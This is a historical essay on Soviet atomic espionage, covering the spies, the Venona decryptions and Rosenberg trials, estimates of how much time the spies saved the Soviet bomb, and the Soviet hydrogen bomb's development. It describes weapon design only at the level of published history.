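Allan Nunn May, a British physicist, was in a position to help with reactors. He joined the Anglo-Canadian laboratory in Montreal in January 1943 and made three visits to Chicago, where physicists were working on plutonium production. In 1945 he gave a Soviet officer samples of two kinds of uranium and a written report on atomic energy. May claimed that most of the report's contents were about to become public anyway. The congressional staff did not believe him, since he had known a great deal that was still secret in 1951, but they could only assume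 that he had passed it on. They ranked the men more by what they knew than by what they were known to have delivered, and placed Bruno Pontecorvo, another physicist from the Canadian project, second only to Fuchs, although they had no proof that he had spied before he disappeared behind the Iron Curtain in 1950.

The GRU also had George Koval, born in America and trained as an engineer in Moscow. The U.S. Army, unaware that he was a Soviet agent, drafted him, found he was good at technical work and sent him to Oak Ridge to work on radiation safety. He later worked at another project site in Ohio. Haynes says Koval was an active source until 1946, but warns that historians do not know how much of the GRU's account is reliable.

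In 2019, Klehr and Haynes used FBI files to identify Oscar Seborer, the most recent addition to the list of known spies. The lawyer Isidore Needleman, who had been the Seborer family's link to Soviet intelligence, told a friend in 1955 that Seborer had given the Soviets "the formula for the 'A' bomb". The friend was an FBI informant, but Seborer was already out of reach, having left the United States in 1951 and settled in the Soviet bloc. KGB files separately mention a Los Alamos source called "Godsend", one of three brothers in a spy ring, which fits Seborer's family.

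In January 2020 The New York Times reported that Seborer had probably known more than the three earlier Los Alamos spies, and that his knowledge had played a crucial role in how quickly the Soviets copied the bomb. Carr examined the laboratory's records and disagreed. Seborer arrived in December 1944 as a private and worked mainly on the electrical circuit that fired the bomb's detonators. He also helped with measurements for the first test and joined the division that assembled weapons after the war. He would have learned little about the physics of the bomb and nothing about making its uranium or plutonium. Carr found no record of what Seborer stole, and judges the material he could reach about as valuable as Greenglass's.

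Carr's argument rests partly on rules that limited technicians to the information their jobs required, but people at Los Alamos did not always follow such rules. Greenglass testified that he picked up information well beyond his duties. The evidence on how active Seborer was is mixed. A 1947 KGB message described his ring as hardly used, but Klehr and Haynes think he may already have been supplying the GRU, and the Soviet government gave him a medal in 1964. He may have passed on more than Carr can document, but nothing found so far supports the claim that he was decisive, and it would be surprising if a technician had matched Fuchs.

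### Why security failed

Groves's security officers read mail and listened to telephone calls but caught no spy at Los Alamos. One reason is that the Army kept the security work to itself. The FBI knew more about Soviet agents, but it took years to find out that the project existed and had no responsibility for checking the project's staff until 1947. Cooperation remained poor even after the FBI learned of the project. When Martin Kamen, a chemist at Berkeley, met a Soviet diplomat in a San Francisco restaurant, the FBI and Army teams following him ran into each other in the doorway.

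Surveillance did stop some leaks. The FBI saw Clarence Hiskey, a chemist at Columbia and then in Chicago, meeting a GRU officer. The Army then called up his reserve commission and posted him to rural Canada for the rest of the war. Klehr told Sarah Pruitt of History.com that officials did not want a trial that would expose the project. The FBI also overheard Joseph Weinberg, a physicist at Berkeley, offering information to a Communist organizer whose house it had bugged. In both cases the FBI was already watching the contact, but nobody was following the people Fuchs and Hall met.

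The Soviet Union was an ally, and American counterintelligence put it fourth on its list of targets, behind Germany, Japan and Italy. The Army tried to hide the project's existence, so it guarded against careless talk by tens of thousands of employees and spent less effort screening the few hundred who knew most. It also wanted to keep the secret from American politicians. *Restricted Data* (Wellerstein, 2021) describes Groves's worry that Congress would discover the project's enormous cost and cut it off or investigate it. Security did fairly well by these standards, since historians know of no German spy who got inside.

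Britain vouched for Fuchs and Nunn May, both British members of the project, and the Americans accepted its word without asking what checks it had made. The British government had known since 1941 that Gestapo reports named Fuchs as a Communist, but it could not confirm this, and a Gestapo accusation against a refugee was not obviously a reason to distrust him.

Stricter vetting would have slowed the Americans down. According to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, American scientists were almost unanimous that the project would have taken considerably longer without its British and Canadian members. Bethe called Fuchs one of the most valuable people in his division. The Americans feared a German bomb, so they hired quickly and relied on their allies' assurances. Some of the choices that sped up the project also gave the Soviet Union access to its work.

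### From the decoded cables to the trials

The first exposure came by luck, when Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected in September 1945 with papers that led to Nunn May, who received a ten-year sentence. According to Time's *Spies*, a notebook among those papers also contained the name Fuchs, but no one saw its significance for four years. In early 1947 the American diplomat Bernard Baruch reportedly told Congress that Soviet delegates at the United Nations were asking questions that required inside information.

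The Venona codebreakers identified Fuchs from Soviet cables sent between June and November 1944. The cables described a scientist who had worked in New York and then at Los Alamos, and few people fitted the details. The FBI and British intelligence settled on Fuchs in August 1949, the month the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. The two governments did not want to reveal in court that they could read Soviet messages, so the British needed a confession. Fuchs denied everything at first but confessed after several interviews. In March 1950 a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison based on his own statements.

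Fuchs did not know his courier's real name, but he described the man to the FBI and identified photographs of Gold, whom the bureau already suspected of industrial spying. Gold denied having been in the West until agents found a map of Santa Fe in his home. He then confessed and told them about a soldier he had met in Albuquerque, at an apartment that Ruth Greenglass had rented. The soldier was her husband, David, who confessed in June 1950 and named Julius Rosenberg. The FBI arrested Rosenberg in July. A jury convicted him and his wife, Ethel, of conspiracy in March 1951, and the government executed them in 1953. Gold was sentenced to 30 years, and David Greenglass served almost ten.

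Gold could expose both Fuchs and Greenglass because the KGB, short of couriers, had broken its own rules by sending him to meet both men on one trip. Haynes told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that without this mistake there would never have been a Rosenberg case. The decoded cables also pointed to Rosenberg and Greenglass, so the FBI might have suspected them anyway, but suspicion was not enough for a trial, as Hall's case shows.

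The codebreakers had identified Hall by name, and the FBI questioned him and Sax for hours in March 1951. Neither confessed, and Gold had never met them. The Nation suggests that Hall may have escaped prosecution because his brother Edward was designing rocket engines for the Air Force, which protected the family to keep him. The timing of Edward's promotion fits this theory, but no document found so far shows that the Air Force intervened. Gardner gave a simpler explanation in his 1950 memo. The FBI could not yet arrest Hall and Sax, he wrote, because its only evidence against them was the cables.

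### Ethel Rosenberg's part

Historians agree that Julius Rosenberg was a Soviet agent, but they still argue about the role of his wife, Ethel. Much of the trial evidence against her came from her brother, David Greenglass, who testified that he had seen her typing up notes for the Soviets. In a 2001 television interview, he admitted that he had lied about her to protect himself and his own wife. In grand jury testimony before the trial, which a judge unsealed in 2015, he swore that he had never spoken to Ethel about staying in the Army to continue spying.

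The newest record is Gardner's memo, which the National Security Agency released after the Rosenbergs' sons requested it in July 2022, according to the Rosenberg Fund for Children's *Recently Released Documents*. Summarizing a KGB cable of 27 November 1944, Gardner wrote that Ethel Rosenberg was a party member who knew about her husband's work, but that "she did not engage in the work herself" because of ill health. An article in The Nation (2025) argues that "the work" plainly meant espionage, and that the memo therefore clears her of taking an active part. Her sons also point out that the KGB gave Ruth Greenglass a cover name but never gave Ethel one.

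Some dispute this reading. In ABC News' *Declassified memo from US codebreaker sheds light on Ethel Rosenberg's Cold War*, Klehr maintains that Ethel conspired with her husband even if she never handled secrets, and Mark Kramer of Harvard calls the meaning of the cable debatable and says other documents implicate her. Haynes believes that she helped to recruit Ruth. The memo does not settle the question, because Gardner was interpreting one cable and had no separate knowledge of what she did. He also wrongly described Greenglass as married to Rosenberg's sister. But the memo does show that seven months before her trial, the government's leading expert on the cables thought she was not an active spy. She knew about her husband's spying and may have encouraged it, but there is no good evidence that she obtained or passed on any atomic secret herself.

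## The first Soviet bomb and how much time the spies saved

By the end of 1945, spies at Los Alamos had described the main features of the American plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union tested its copy on 29 August 1949, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. How much time the spies saved depends on what held the Soviet project up during those four years.

### Who read the intelligence

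Kurchatov, the scientific leader, was the only scientist in the Soviet project who saw all the intelligence. With special permission he passed parts of it to Khariton, the chief designer of the bomb, and to a few others. Most of the people who built the first bomb learned only in the 1990s that they had followed an American design, according to *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001). Shamberg, an economist who knew some of the participants, studied Russian publications.

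Kurchatov therefore had to guide his colleagues without revealing how he knew which research to pursue. Holloway, quoted by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), says Kurchatov did this by proposing promising lines of research and suggesting ideas in meetings and seminars. The physicists then did the research themselves. At the design laboratory, Khariton gave engineers general instructions, and they had to justify their own choice of components. This secrecy protected the spies, but many people had to work out answers their superiors already had on paper.

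In a July 1943 memorandum, Kurchatov reviewed 237 foreign reports. By Shamberg's count, 61 dealt with reactors, 55 with the chemistry of uranium, 47 with enrichment by diffusion or centrifuge, and only ten with the design of a uranium bomb. Detailed material on implosion arrived later, once Fuchs and Hall were at Los Alamos. In September 1945 the committee running the project set up a bureau under the intelligence general Pavel Sudoplatov to translate and process the foreign documents.

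The secrecy makes participants' memories hard to use as evidence. Several hundred veterans and other Russians met at Dubna, near Moscow, in 1996, and many speakers said they had worked without foreign intelligence. Reed and Kramish, in *Trinity at Dubna*, ask how the speakers could know. They point out that the one or two people who received a report would have looked like geniuses to their subordinates because they always guessed right. A physicist may sincerely remember solving a problem alone, unaware that Kurchatov had chosen it because he knew it had a solution.

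### Checking and copying the American design

Kurchatov worried from the start that the reports might have been fabricated to mislead Soviet scientists, and Khariton shared the concern. At 89, Khariton told the journalist Andrew Higgins, in *Cambridge man who led the Russian race for the bomb*, that the spies had sent sketches but not all the calculations. "We had to repeat all the work done by the Americans," he said, to make sure the sketches were not disinformation. His laboratory did extensive experimental work before it accepted the design as genuine.

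According to Shamberg, the Soviet designers had data on the bomb's nuclear charge but none on how to detonate it. But Greenglass had supplied a sample of part of the triggering mechanism, and Seborer had worked on the firing circuit. If Shamberg is right, what the two men passed on was either inadequate or never reached the designers.

Some Soviet scientists did not want to copy the American bomb. Khariton's group was already working on its own design and was reluctant to put it aside. Kapitsa wrote to Stalin in November 1945 that the project was merely trying everything the Americans had done, and that the American way was long and expensive. He also complained that Beria, who ran the project, was like a conductor who waved the baton but could not read the score. Kapitsa left the governing committee the next month and lost his position as head of his institute in 1946.

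Khariton came to support copying the American design. The Americans had shown that their bomb worked, and relations with the United States were getting worse. Stalin and Beria did not fully trust Soviet scientists to produce an original design. The scientists also had a personal reason to prefer a proven bomb. Veterans of the project recalled hearing that Beria kept a list of participants, and that those due the highest honors if the test succeeded would be shot if it failed. The story is hearsay, but Khariton told Higgins that people at the laboratory expected to suffer if the bomb failed.

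When the bomb exploded, Beria kissed Kurchatov and then telephoned an observation post to speak to Mikhail Meshcheryakov. The United States had invited Meshcheryakov to watch its tests at Bikini Atoll in 1946, so he was one of the few Soviet scientists who had seen an atomic explosion. Beria asked him whether this one looked the same. Beria called Stalin only after Meshcheryakov had reassured him.

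Khariton and Smirnov wrote that copying the American design forced the scientists to slow down work on their own, more efficient one. Experiments on the Soviet design began in the spring of 1948, and a 1949 report showed that it was better than the American one. The Soviet Union tested it on 24 September 1951. It was much lighter than the first Soviet bomb and about twice as powerful.

### The Smyth Report

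The Soviet project could also draw on a public source. On 11 August 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American government released the official history of the Manhattan Project, now known as the Smyth Report after its author, the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The report describes the size of the effort, the different routes to fissile material and the technical problems each posed. It contains little about the design of the bombs.

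Groves, who was obsessive about security, approved the release. Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* gives several reasons. Officials believed that citizens of a democracy should know something about such a weapon, and they expected the Soviet Union to learn most of its contents anyway. A single authorized account would also show journalists and tens of thousands of former employees what they could and could not discuss. Groves feared that without one, piecemeal leaks would start a quarrel among scientists that would end up in Congress.

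Groves regarded the most advanced technical details as the secrets worth keeping. His critics thought that even a general outline would save a rival a great deal of time. Gordin's *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009) finds the critics more right than wrong. Soviet readers used the report as a guide to enrichment methods and a checklist of problems to solve. Reed and Kramish write that Soviet publishers had printed tens of thousands of copies in translation by the end of 1945.

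The Smyth Report served as a textbook for the thousands of engineers the Soviet project was drafting, who knew nothing about nuclear energy. Because it was published, all of them could study it, while Kurchatov could show a stolen document to only a handful of people.

Shamberg credits the report with leading the Soviets to choose gaseous diffusion as their main method of enriching uranium, though intelligence also supported that choice. Soviet specialists concluded that the Americans had published so much about diffusion because they thought no other country could build the equipment. That expectation had some basis, since machines broke down and almost no enriched uranium reached the end of the line when the first sections of the Soviet plant started up in 1948. German scientists who inspected the plant said they were astonished by its size and quality, but they could not help. Beria gave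 the managers three months to fix it and told them to prepare for prison if they failed.

Even after repairs, the plant could not enrich uranium enough for a bomb. A second plant, which separated uranium with a giant electromagnet, enriched it further and supplied the uranium for the 1951 test. The Soviet Union used two of the three processes that the Americans had used, although it could read about all three. Knowing the American results helped Soviet scientists choose a process sooner, but they still had to make it work. Britain did not master diffusion until 1956, and France did not until 1967.

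### Uranium, plutonium and the pace of the work

For the first two years after the war, the Soviet program's worst shortage was uranium. Groves's Combined Development Trust, a joint organization with the British, controlled nearly all of the world's known supply. According to Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, the ore in American hands was often at least half uranium, while Soviet ore might contain 1 or 2%. The United States and its allies also restricted exports of equipment that could help process the ore. In 1945 the Soviet Union had only about a tenth of the uranium Kurchatov needed for his first reactor, and donkeys and occasionally camels were carrying ore down mountain paths in the Pamirs.

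The Soviets closed the gap with German uranium. In May 1945 a Soviet team that included Khariton went to Germany to look for nuclear materials and found a large store of uranium compounds. The Germans had taken part of it from occupied Belgium, whose colony in the Congo was the main source of the ore that Groves was buying up. Reed and Kramish report that this find, which did not depend on American research, saved the Soviet project perhaps a year. By some estimates, all the spies together saved no more time than that.

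More than 250 survey teams then searched the Soviet Union and found 50 deposits. Uranium had seemed rare mainly because hardly anyone had needed it. By Shamberg's figures, mines in Soviet-controlled Eastern Europe supplied about three times as much uranium as the main Soviet mining enterprise in 1947, and about six times as much in 1950. Over those three years the combined output grew almost sevenfold. The attempt to corner the uranium market delayed the first Soviet reactors, but it could not work for long because the Soviet government had such a large territory to prospect.

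The uranium shortage also pushed the Soviet project toward plutonium. In *Red Cloud at Dawn*, Gordin explains that poor ore was good enough for making plutonium, while extracting enough uranium-235 for a simple uranium bomb would have been slower and more expensive. A plutonium bomb requires implosion, which is much harder to design, but the spies had supplied the design. This helped the Soviet Union get around the leader's control of the raw material.

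Kurchatov's research reactor first sustained a chain reaction on 25 December 1946, and the first Soviet bomb exploded 32 months later. In the United States, the same interval had been 31 months. Reed and Kramish point out the match, which is striking because the Americans had no earlier program to copy. The intelligence may still have helped at this stage, since the Soviet Union was a poorer country recovering from an invasion and might have taken far longer without it. But the stolen information plainly did not allow it to build reactors and chemical plants faster than the Americans had.

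The last year before the test shows most clearly that a lack of plutonium was delaying the bomb. A 1946 decree had ordered the designers to have experimental bombs ready by September 1947. In February 1948 the government admitted that the work had proved harder than expected and set a new date of March 1949. According to Shamberg, the designers had solved all their problems by January 1949, but there was still no plutonium for a bomb. The reactor meant to make it had started in June 1948, but it broke down repeatedly, shut in January for major repairs and restarted only in late March.

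Separating the plutonium from the spent fuel was also difficult. The chemists' process purified it over a thousand times less well than they had predicted, and they had to redevelop it from scratch. There was enough plutonium for one bomb by the end of June, and deliveries continued into August. The designers used the wait to run tests, but they could probably have finished some months later without delaying the explosion.

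Intelligence helped here in places. Kurchatov learned from it, for example, that waste products can build up inside a reactor and stall it. But much of the skill in reprocessing fuel and working the metal was tacit, and Vladimir Barkovsky, who had handled technical intelligence in wartime London, said the details were practically impossible to steal.

The Soviet government used forced labor and ignored safety to make up for some of what it lacked. About 45,000 people, mostly prisoners, built the plutonium complex in the Urals in 1947 and 1948. In 1949, more than 30% of the workers in its reprocessing plant received at least 20 times the annual radiation dose that American rules allowed in the 1990s. Liya Sokhina, a young chemist there, collected plutonium dust from the rafters with a broom, without a mask or gloves. At Dubna she said that American secrets and the Smyth Report had helped,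 but that Soviet scientists had to do the hard and dangerous work of producing the plutonium.

### Estimates of the time saved

The first public estimates came from American officials soon after Fuchs's arrest. In a November 1950 interview, Gordon Dean, who chaired the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years. *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a newspaper report of the interview, also gives Dean's view that only about 150 people in the United States knew how to make the bomb, and that Fuchs knew all about it. This is good reason to think that Fuchs did serious damage, but it does not establish how long Soviet physicists would have needed to find out the same things on their own.

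In April 1951 the staff of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that Fuchs, Pontecorvo, Nunn May and Greenglass had saved the Soviet Union at least 18 months. They argued that if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviet Union had learned from spies by the end of 1945, the American project would be at least 18 months further ahead. But information saves time only when the lack of it is causing delay. The Americans had spent much of the war finding out which methods worked, while the Soviet project was also short of uranium and factories. The staff also counted Pontecorvo without proof that he had spied, and left out Hall. They did accept that the Soviet Union could eventually have succeeded without the spies.

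Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* gives the best-known estimate, that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. The spies would then have saved two to three years. He bases this on the strength of Soviet physics and radiochemistry, the competence of Soviet engineers and the progress of research before the German invasion. These are good reasons to expect a delay of a few years rather than a decade, but they don't show whether it would have been one year or three.

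Khariton gave the same range, telling Higgins that spying "brought forward our explosion by two or three years". But according to Shamberg, several Russian publications say that using the American design saved a year. The estimates may differ because the design was only part of what the spies sent.

Khariton's estimate deserves some weight because he had little wish to flatter the spies. He agreed to the interview partly out of anger at retired KGB officers who claimed to be the true fathers of Soviet nuclear weapons. In *The Khariton version*, he and Smirnov reject the claim that intelligence, rather than Soviet physicists, was responsible for the first bomb. In a 1994 newspaper article, they argued that stolen material was useful only to people with the science and industry to exploit it. Their argument about who deserves the credit is compatible with a saving of several years, because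 physicists who could have built the bomb alone would still have built it sooner with a working design.

Gordin doubts whether the spies saved any time. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* he describes how laboriously Soviet scientists checked and adapted the intelligence they received, and he leaves open whether this took as long as doing the work from scratch. He concedes that the intelligence "surely saved much uncertainty".

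He is right that a stolen blueprint is not a finished bomb, but his argument probably goes too far. Checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, because the checker knows the expected answer and can ignore the alternatives. The Soviet scientists would also have needed many of the same measurements for a bomb of their own design, so not all of the checking was extra work. Khariton complained about having to repeat the American calculations but still thought he had gained years.

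Copying a tested design made a long delay less likely, even if it did little to bring forward the most likely date of success. An untried design might have failed, and the project had only enough plutonium for about one attempt. After a failure, producing more would have taken months, and the people best able to correct the fault might have been killed.

The dates of the two tests provide a rough check on all these figures. The Soviet Union had no plutonium for a bomb before the middle of 1949, so a Soviet design ready by then would have caused no delay. The Soviet Union's own design was tested successfully in September 1951, two years after the copy. Without the copy, scientists would have started serious work on their own design before 1948, but they would have lacked the experience of building a bomb. A saving of one to two years fits this record best. Three years is possible if intelligence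 also sped up work on the reactors and chemical plants, but the evidence for that is weaker.

### Three counterfactuals

All these estimates are about a world without spies, in which the Americans still use the bomb and publish the Smyth Report.

Without either spies or publication, Soviet engineers would have had no textbook, and Kurchatov would have had much less reason to choose one method of enrichment over another. None of the estimates covers this case. The delay would probably have been longer than the sum of the delays from losing each source alone, because the two sources overlapped. Spies could have obtained much of what the Smyth Report contains, and readers of the report could have guessed some of what the spies sent. But complete silence was hardly realistic, because so many former employees were free to talk. Steury also lists the certainty that a bomb would work as an "incalculable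 advantage", and no secrecy about methods could have removed that after Hiroshima.

Without an American program, the Soviet project would have lacked its main motive as well as its sources. Holloway said in American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima* that Stalin and the other leaders saw the bombing as directed against the Soviet Union. Before the war, most Soviet experts had thought practical use of atomic energy was at least 15 to 20 years away.

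Opinions differ far more widely about how soon the Soviet Union would have built a bomb without the Manhattan Project than about how much time the spies saved. Andranik Petrosyants, who worked on the Soviet project and later ran the country's atomic energy agency, believed that Soviet scientists would have had a bomb within a couple of years if Germany had not invaded. Shamberg calls this patriotic but far from reality. He thinks that without the war and the fear of a German bomb, perhaps nobody would have built nuclear weapons in the twentieth century. Both men imagined a world without the war rather than one without the Manhattan Project, but their disagreement shows how little the evidence constrains the answer once the reason for hurrying is gone.

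Without an American program, no one would have been buying up the Congo's uranium, which would have helped the Soviet Union but hardly made up for the loss of everything it learned from that program. A delay of one to three years without spies is therefore close to a minimum for the delay without any American program, which might have been five years or several decades.

### Western forecasts

American forecasters were trying to predict the actual date of the first Soviet bomb, which depended on all these influences, though they knew about only some of them. Gordin and Steury record the forecasters' predictions.

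| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| General Groves | September 1945 | In seven to ten years at a peacetime pace |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | In about six years |
| General Groves | November 1945 | In 15 to 20 years if built in complete secrecy |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | In perhaps two years |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | In about five years |
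| CIA | October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps not before 1970 |
| CIA | July 1948 to August 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

Five days before the Soviet test, the CIA issued its last forecast of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. Its analysts had studied the question for almost three years, and their forecasts had become more precise but less accurate. British intelligence did somewhat better, predicting a bomb by January 1951.

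Both services relied too heavily on the assumption that the Soviet Union was short of uranium. The CIA's analysts were mostly physicists and engineers, and they trusted geological surveys from before the war. In early 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for so much was in making uranium metal. The analysts calculated that the shipments implied more uranium than their estimates of Soviet ore allowed, but they did not change those estimates.

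In June 1947, CIA analysts assumed that the Soviet Union had, at best, just reached the stage of Fermi's first reactor. Their worst case was that it would then move as fast as the Americans had and have a bomb by January 1950. But Kurchatov's reactor had started in December 1946, and Stalin had ordered everyone to keep it secret. Adding to that date the time the Americans took to get from their first reactor to their first bomb gives early August 1949, about three weeks before the actual test. If the CIA had known about the reactor, it could have forecast the test accurately without knowing about any spies.

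The forecasters did not account for spies, so their dates also help in estimating how much time spying saved. Szilard, Bethe and Seitz expected a Soviet bomb in about 1951, which is also the earlier of Holloway's dates for a Soviet Union without spies. Perhaps the physicists correctly judged what the country could do unaided, and spying explains why the bomb came sooner. But the agreement is weak evidence, because the physicists did not foresee how ruthlessly Stalin would drive the work or how soon he would find uranium. Their date may be right only because their errors cancelled out.

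### The bomb and the Korean War

A gain of a year or two would matter more if it changed what Stalin did, and the strongest claim that it did concerns Korea. Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev argue in *Spies* that Stalin at first refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared the United States would intervene, then agreed in 1950 partly because he believed Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the Americans. North Korea invaded that June.

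If the bomb did influence Stalin, even a modest delay could have mattered. He gave his approval in the first months of 1950, so a test delayed by only half a year would have come too late to affect his decision. The claim therefore does not depend on Holloway's estimate of two or three years.

But the Soviet Union had hardly any nuclear weapons to deter anyone with, while the United States had hundreds. Khariton suggested to Higgins that a shortage of plutonium left Moscow with no bombs between the tests of 1949 and 1951. Shamberg reports that the laboratory made its first production bombs in 1950, but took them apart and stored them instead of giving them to the armed forces. Reed and Kramish write that Khariton accepted the first three weapons from the new factory only in December 1951. The three accounts disagree about how many bombs existed, but in all of them the Soviet forces had none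 ready when the war began.

Stalin kept the 1949 test secret, although a state can gain from a weapon that its opponent merely believes it has. President Truman announced the test on 23 September, which astonished the Soviet government. Gordin attributes Stalin's silence to fear that the news would provoke an American attack before the Soviet Union had built up a stockpile. At that point Stalin apparently thought that his one successful test endangered the country as much as it protected it.

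Stalin also had other reasons to change his mind. The Communists had won the civil war in China in 1949, and American troops had left South Korea the same year. Either event could have persuaded him that the United States would stay out. The bomb may have added to his confidence, but the case that he needed it to approve the invasion is weak.

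## Espionage and the Soviet hydrogen bomb

The spies at Los Alamos had described an atomic bomb that worked. Fuchs also passed on American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, but before anyone knew whether they would work, and the main one was wrong.

An atomic bomb works by fission alone. A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, uses a fission bomb to set off fusion, the joining of light nuclei such as those of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Designers can make a hydrogen bomb almost as powerful as they like by adding fuel, but they cannot scale up a fission bomb this way.

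### An American idea that did not work

From 1942 to 1950, the physicist Edward Teller promoted a design called the Super. A fission bomb would heat part of a body of liquid deuterium until it fused, and the reaction would spread through the rest. In April 1946, Teller chaired a secret conference at Los Alamos to review the idea, and Fuchs attended.

The first proper calculations showed that the Super would probably not work. Hirsch and Mathews (1990) describe these calculations in *The H-Bomb*, using a secret history that Bethe wrote in 1952. In 1950 the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett found that starting the reaction would take far more tritium, a scarce and costly form of hydrogen, than Teller's group had assumed. Ulam and Fermi then found that even if the reaction started, it would probably die out because heat would escape faster than fusion could replace it. Bethe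 concluded that "every important point of the 1946 thermonuclear program had been wrong".

In early 1951 Ulam and Teller found a hydrogen bomb design that worked. It has two stages, in which a fission bomb compresses a separate store of fusion fuel. Ulam first thought of using the bomb's shock wave to compress the fuel, and Teller proposed using its radiation instead. The United States tested the design in the Pacific on 1 November 1952. The test, called Mike, released more energy than ten million tons of TNT and destroyed an island, but the apparatus weighed about 80 tons and was not a usable weapon.

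### What Fuchs passed on

Reports of an American "superbomb" reached Moscow in 1945. Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* traces what happened to them using original Soviet documents, though he is not a neutral witness because he helped develop the Soviet bomb of 1955. By September 1945 Soviet intelligence had a fairly specific account of the Super. That month the physicist Yakov Frenkel, who knew nothing of the reports, suggested to Kurchatov that an atomic bomb might set off fusion. In November Beria had an envoy ask the Danish physicist Niels Bohr about the superbomb. Bohr thought a bomb made of some new substance "unreal", which strengthened the case for concentrating on the atomic bomb. A small group under Zeldovich began theoretical work on fusion in June 1946.

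Fuchs left Los Alamos that month, so he knew nothing of later American work. In September 1947 he told his Soviet contact in London, Alexander Feklisov, that Fermi and Teller had in effect proved that the Super would work, although they had not.

On 13 March 1948 Fuchs handed over documents that described the Super in detail, including a way of igniting it that he had invented with the mathematician John von Neumann. The two had filed a patent application for it in May 1946, according to *John von Neumann and Klaus Fuchs* (Bernstein, 2010). Their device used a fission bomb's radiation to compress a small amount of fusion fuel. Teller relied on the same principle in 1951, but Fuchs and von Neumann intended it only to start the Super's reaction. The documents assumed that the reaction would then spread. De Geer (2018) recalls in *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* that the Soviet intelligence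 veteran Barkovsky confirmed the handover at Dubna in 1996 and showed sketches of the patent.

Stalin, Molotov and Beria received a translation in April. On 10 June the government ordered Khariton's laboratory to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible. It also gave the Academy's Physics Institute 48 hours to set up a group of theorists under Igor Tamm. The order gave a room of his own to one of the theorists, Andrei Sakharov, who later became famous as a dissident.

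Zeldovich had permission to read the 1948 documents. His group was working on the Tube, a Soviet version of the Super, and liked the idea of a separate igniter. But the group did not follow Fuchs's version, which used radiation. Goncharov explains in *The Race Accelerates* that the physicists thought the shock from the fission bomb could do the same job more simply, as a report Khariton drafted in December 1950 shows. They kept the radiation method as a backup and never analyzed it.

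The Americans, who had the same invention, began studying it more intensively in October 1949 and tested a modified version in May 1951. According to Hirsch and Mathews, Teller's half of the breakthrough extended an idea from that test. Bernstein writes that neither country's program used what Fuchs and von Neumann had devised, but that is hard to reconcile with the American test.

### The layered bomb of 1953

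In the autumn of 1948, while working in Tamm's group to check Zeldovich's calculations, Sakharov thought of a different bomb, with alternating layers of fusion fuel and uranium. The Soviets called it the Sloika, after a layered pastry. Unknown to Sakharov, Teller had thought of something similar in 1946 but had lost interest because its yield could not be increased indefinitely.

Sakharov's colleague Vitaly Ginzburg proposed a better fusion fuel, but he could not judge it without knowing how readily two forms of hydrogen fuse. Soviet intelligence already had the figures, and in March 1949 Khariton asked Beria to let Tamm see them. Two officials advised against showing intelligence documents to "extra" people but agreed to send the figures without naming the source. Tamm received them on 27 April, twelve days after *Physical Review* published similar data. Ginzburg used these figures and found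 his fuel far more promising than he had thought.

The Soviet Union tested the layered bomb on 12 August 1953. It was about 20 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb, and an aircraft could carry it. A panel that included Bethe and Fermi studied the fallout and concluded that the bomb was not a Teller-Ulam design. Bethe later called it "a glorified booster", meaning a fission bomb with some help from fusion.

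Americans have tended to dismiss the layered bomb ever since. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, use newer Russian sources to argue that the bomb's designers saw it as a useful weapon and planned a much larger version. That version proved difficult and expensive. Goncharov thinks a November 1953 government order to develop it distracted the theorists from looking for a better design.

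### The two-stage bomb of 1955

Soviet physicists gave up on the Tube in December 1953. In January 1954 Zeldovich and Sakharov sketched a design in which a fission explosion would compress a layered bomb. Sakharov had mentioned the idea in 1949, and another physicist, Viktor Davidenko, had been pressing for it since 1952. Zeldovich and Sakharov expected hot gas to do the compressing, overlooked the bomb's radiation, and doubted that the scheme would work.

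On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a 15-megaton bomb in a test called Bravo. By Goncharov's account, news of the test convinced the Soviet physicists that an effective design existed. Having ruled out the Tube and a large layered bomb, they concluded that the design must have two stages. Within about two months they worked out how to use radiation for the compression. On 22 November 1955 the Soviet Union tested a two-stage bomb, deliberately reduced to about half its full power, which released the energy of 1.6 million tons of TNT.

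| Step | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Realized that the Super, or Tube, would not work | 1950 | December 1953 |
| Found the two-stage radiation design | Early 1951 | March–April 1954 |
| Tested it | November 1952 | November 1955 |

The Soviet Union was about three years behind the United States at every step. Once it had the idea for the bomb, it built it about as fast as the Americans had, so the lag came from the time it took to find the idea. Some accounts give a lag of only ten months, but *Sakharov's H-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1990) points out that these accounts compare the American Mike device with the Soviet layered bomb, which was a different kind of weapon.

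### Whether the Soviet physicists had help

Bethe and Teller were already arguing about the value of Fuchs's information in 1952. Bethe wrote that a Soviet program based on it "must have led to the same failure". Teller replied that participants at the 1946 conference, which Fuchs had attended and Bethe had not, had already discussed the use of radiation. He called the 1951 invention "a relatively slight modification" of those ideas. The argument was partly about blame, because if Teller was right, J. Robert Oppenheimer and others who had opposed a crash program had wasted an American lead.

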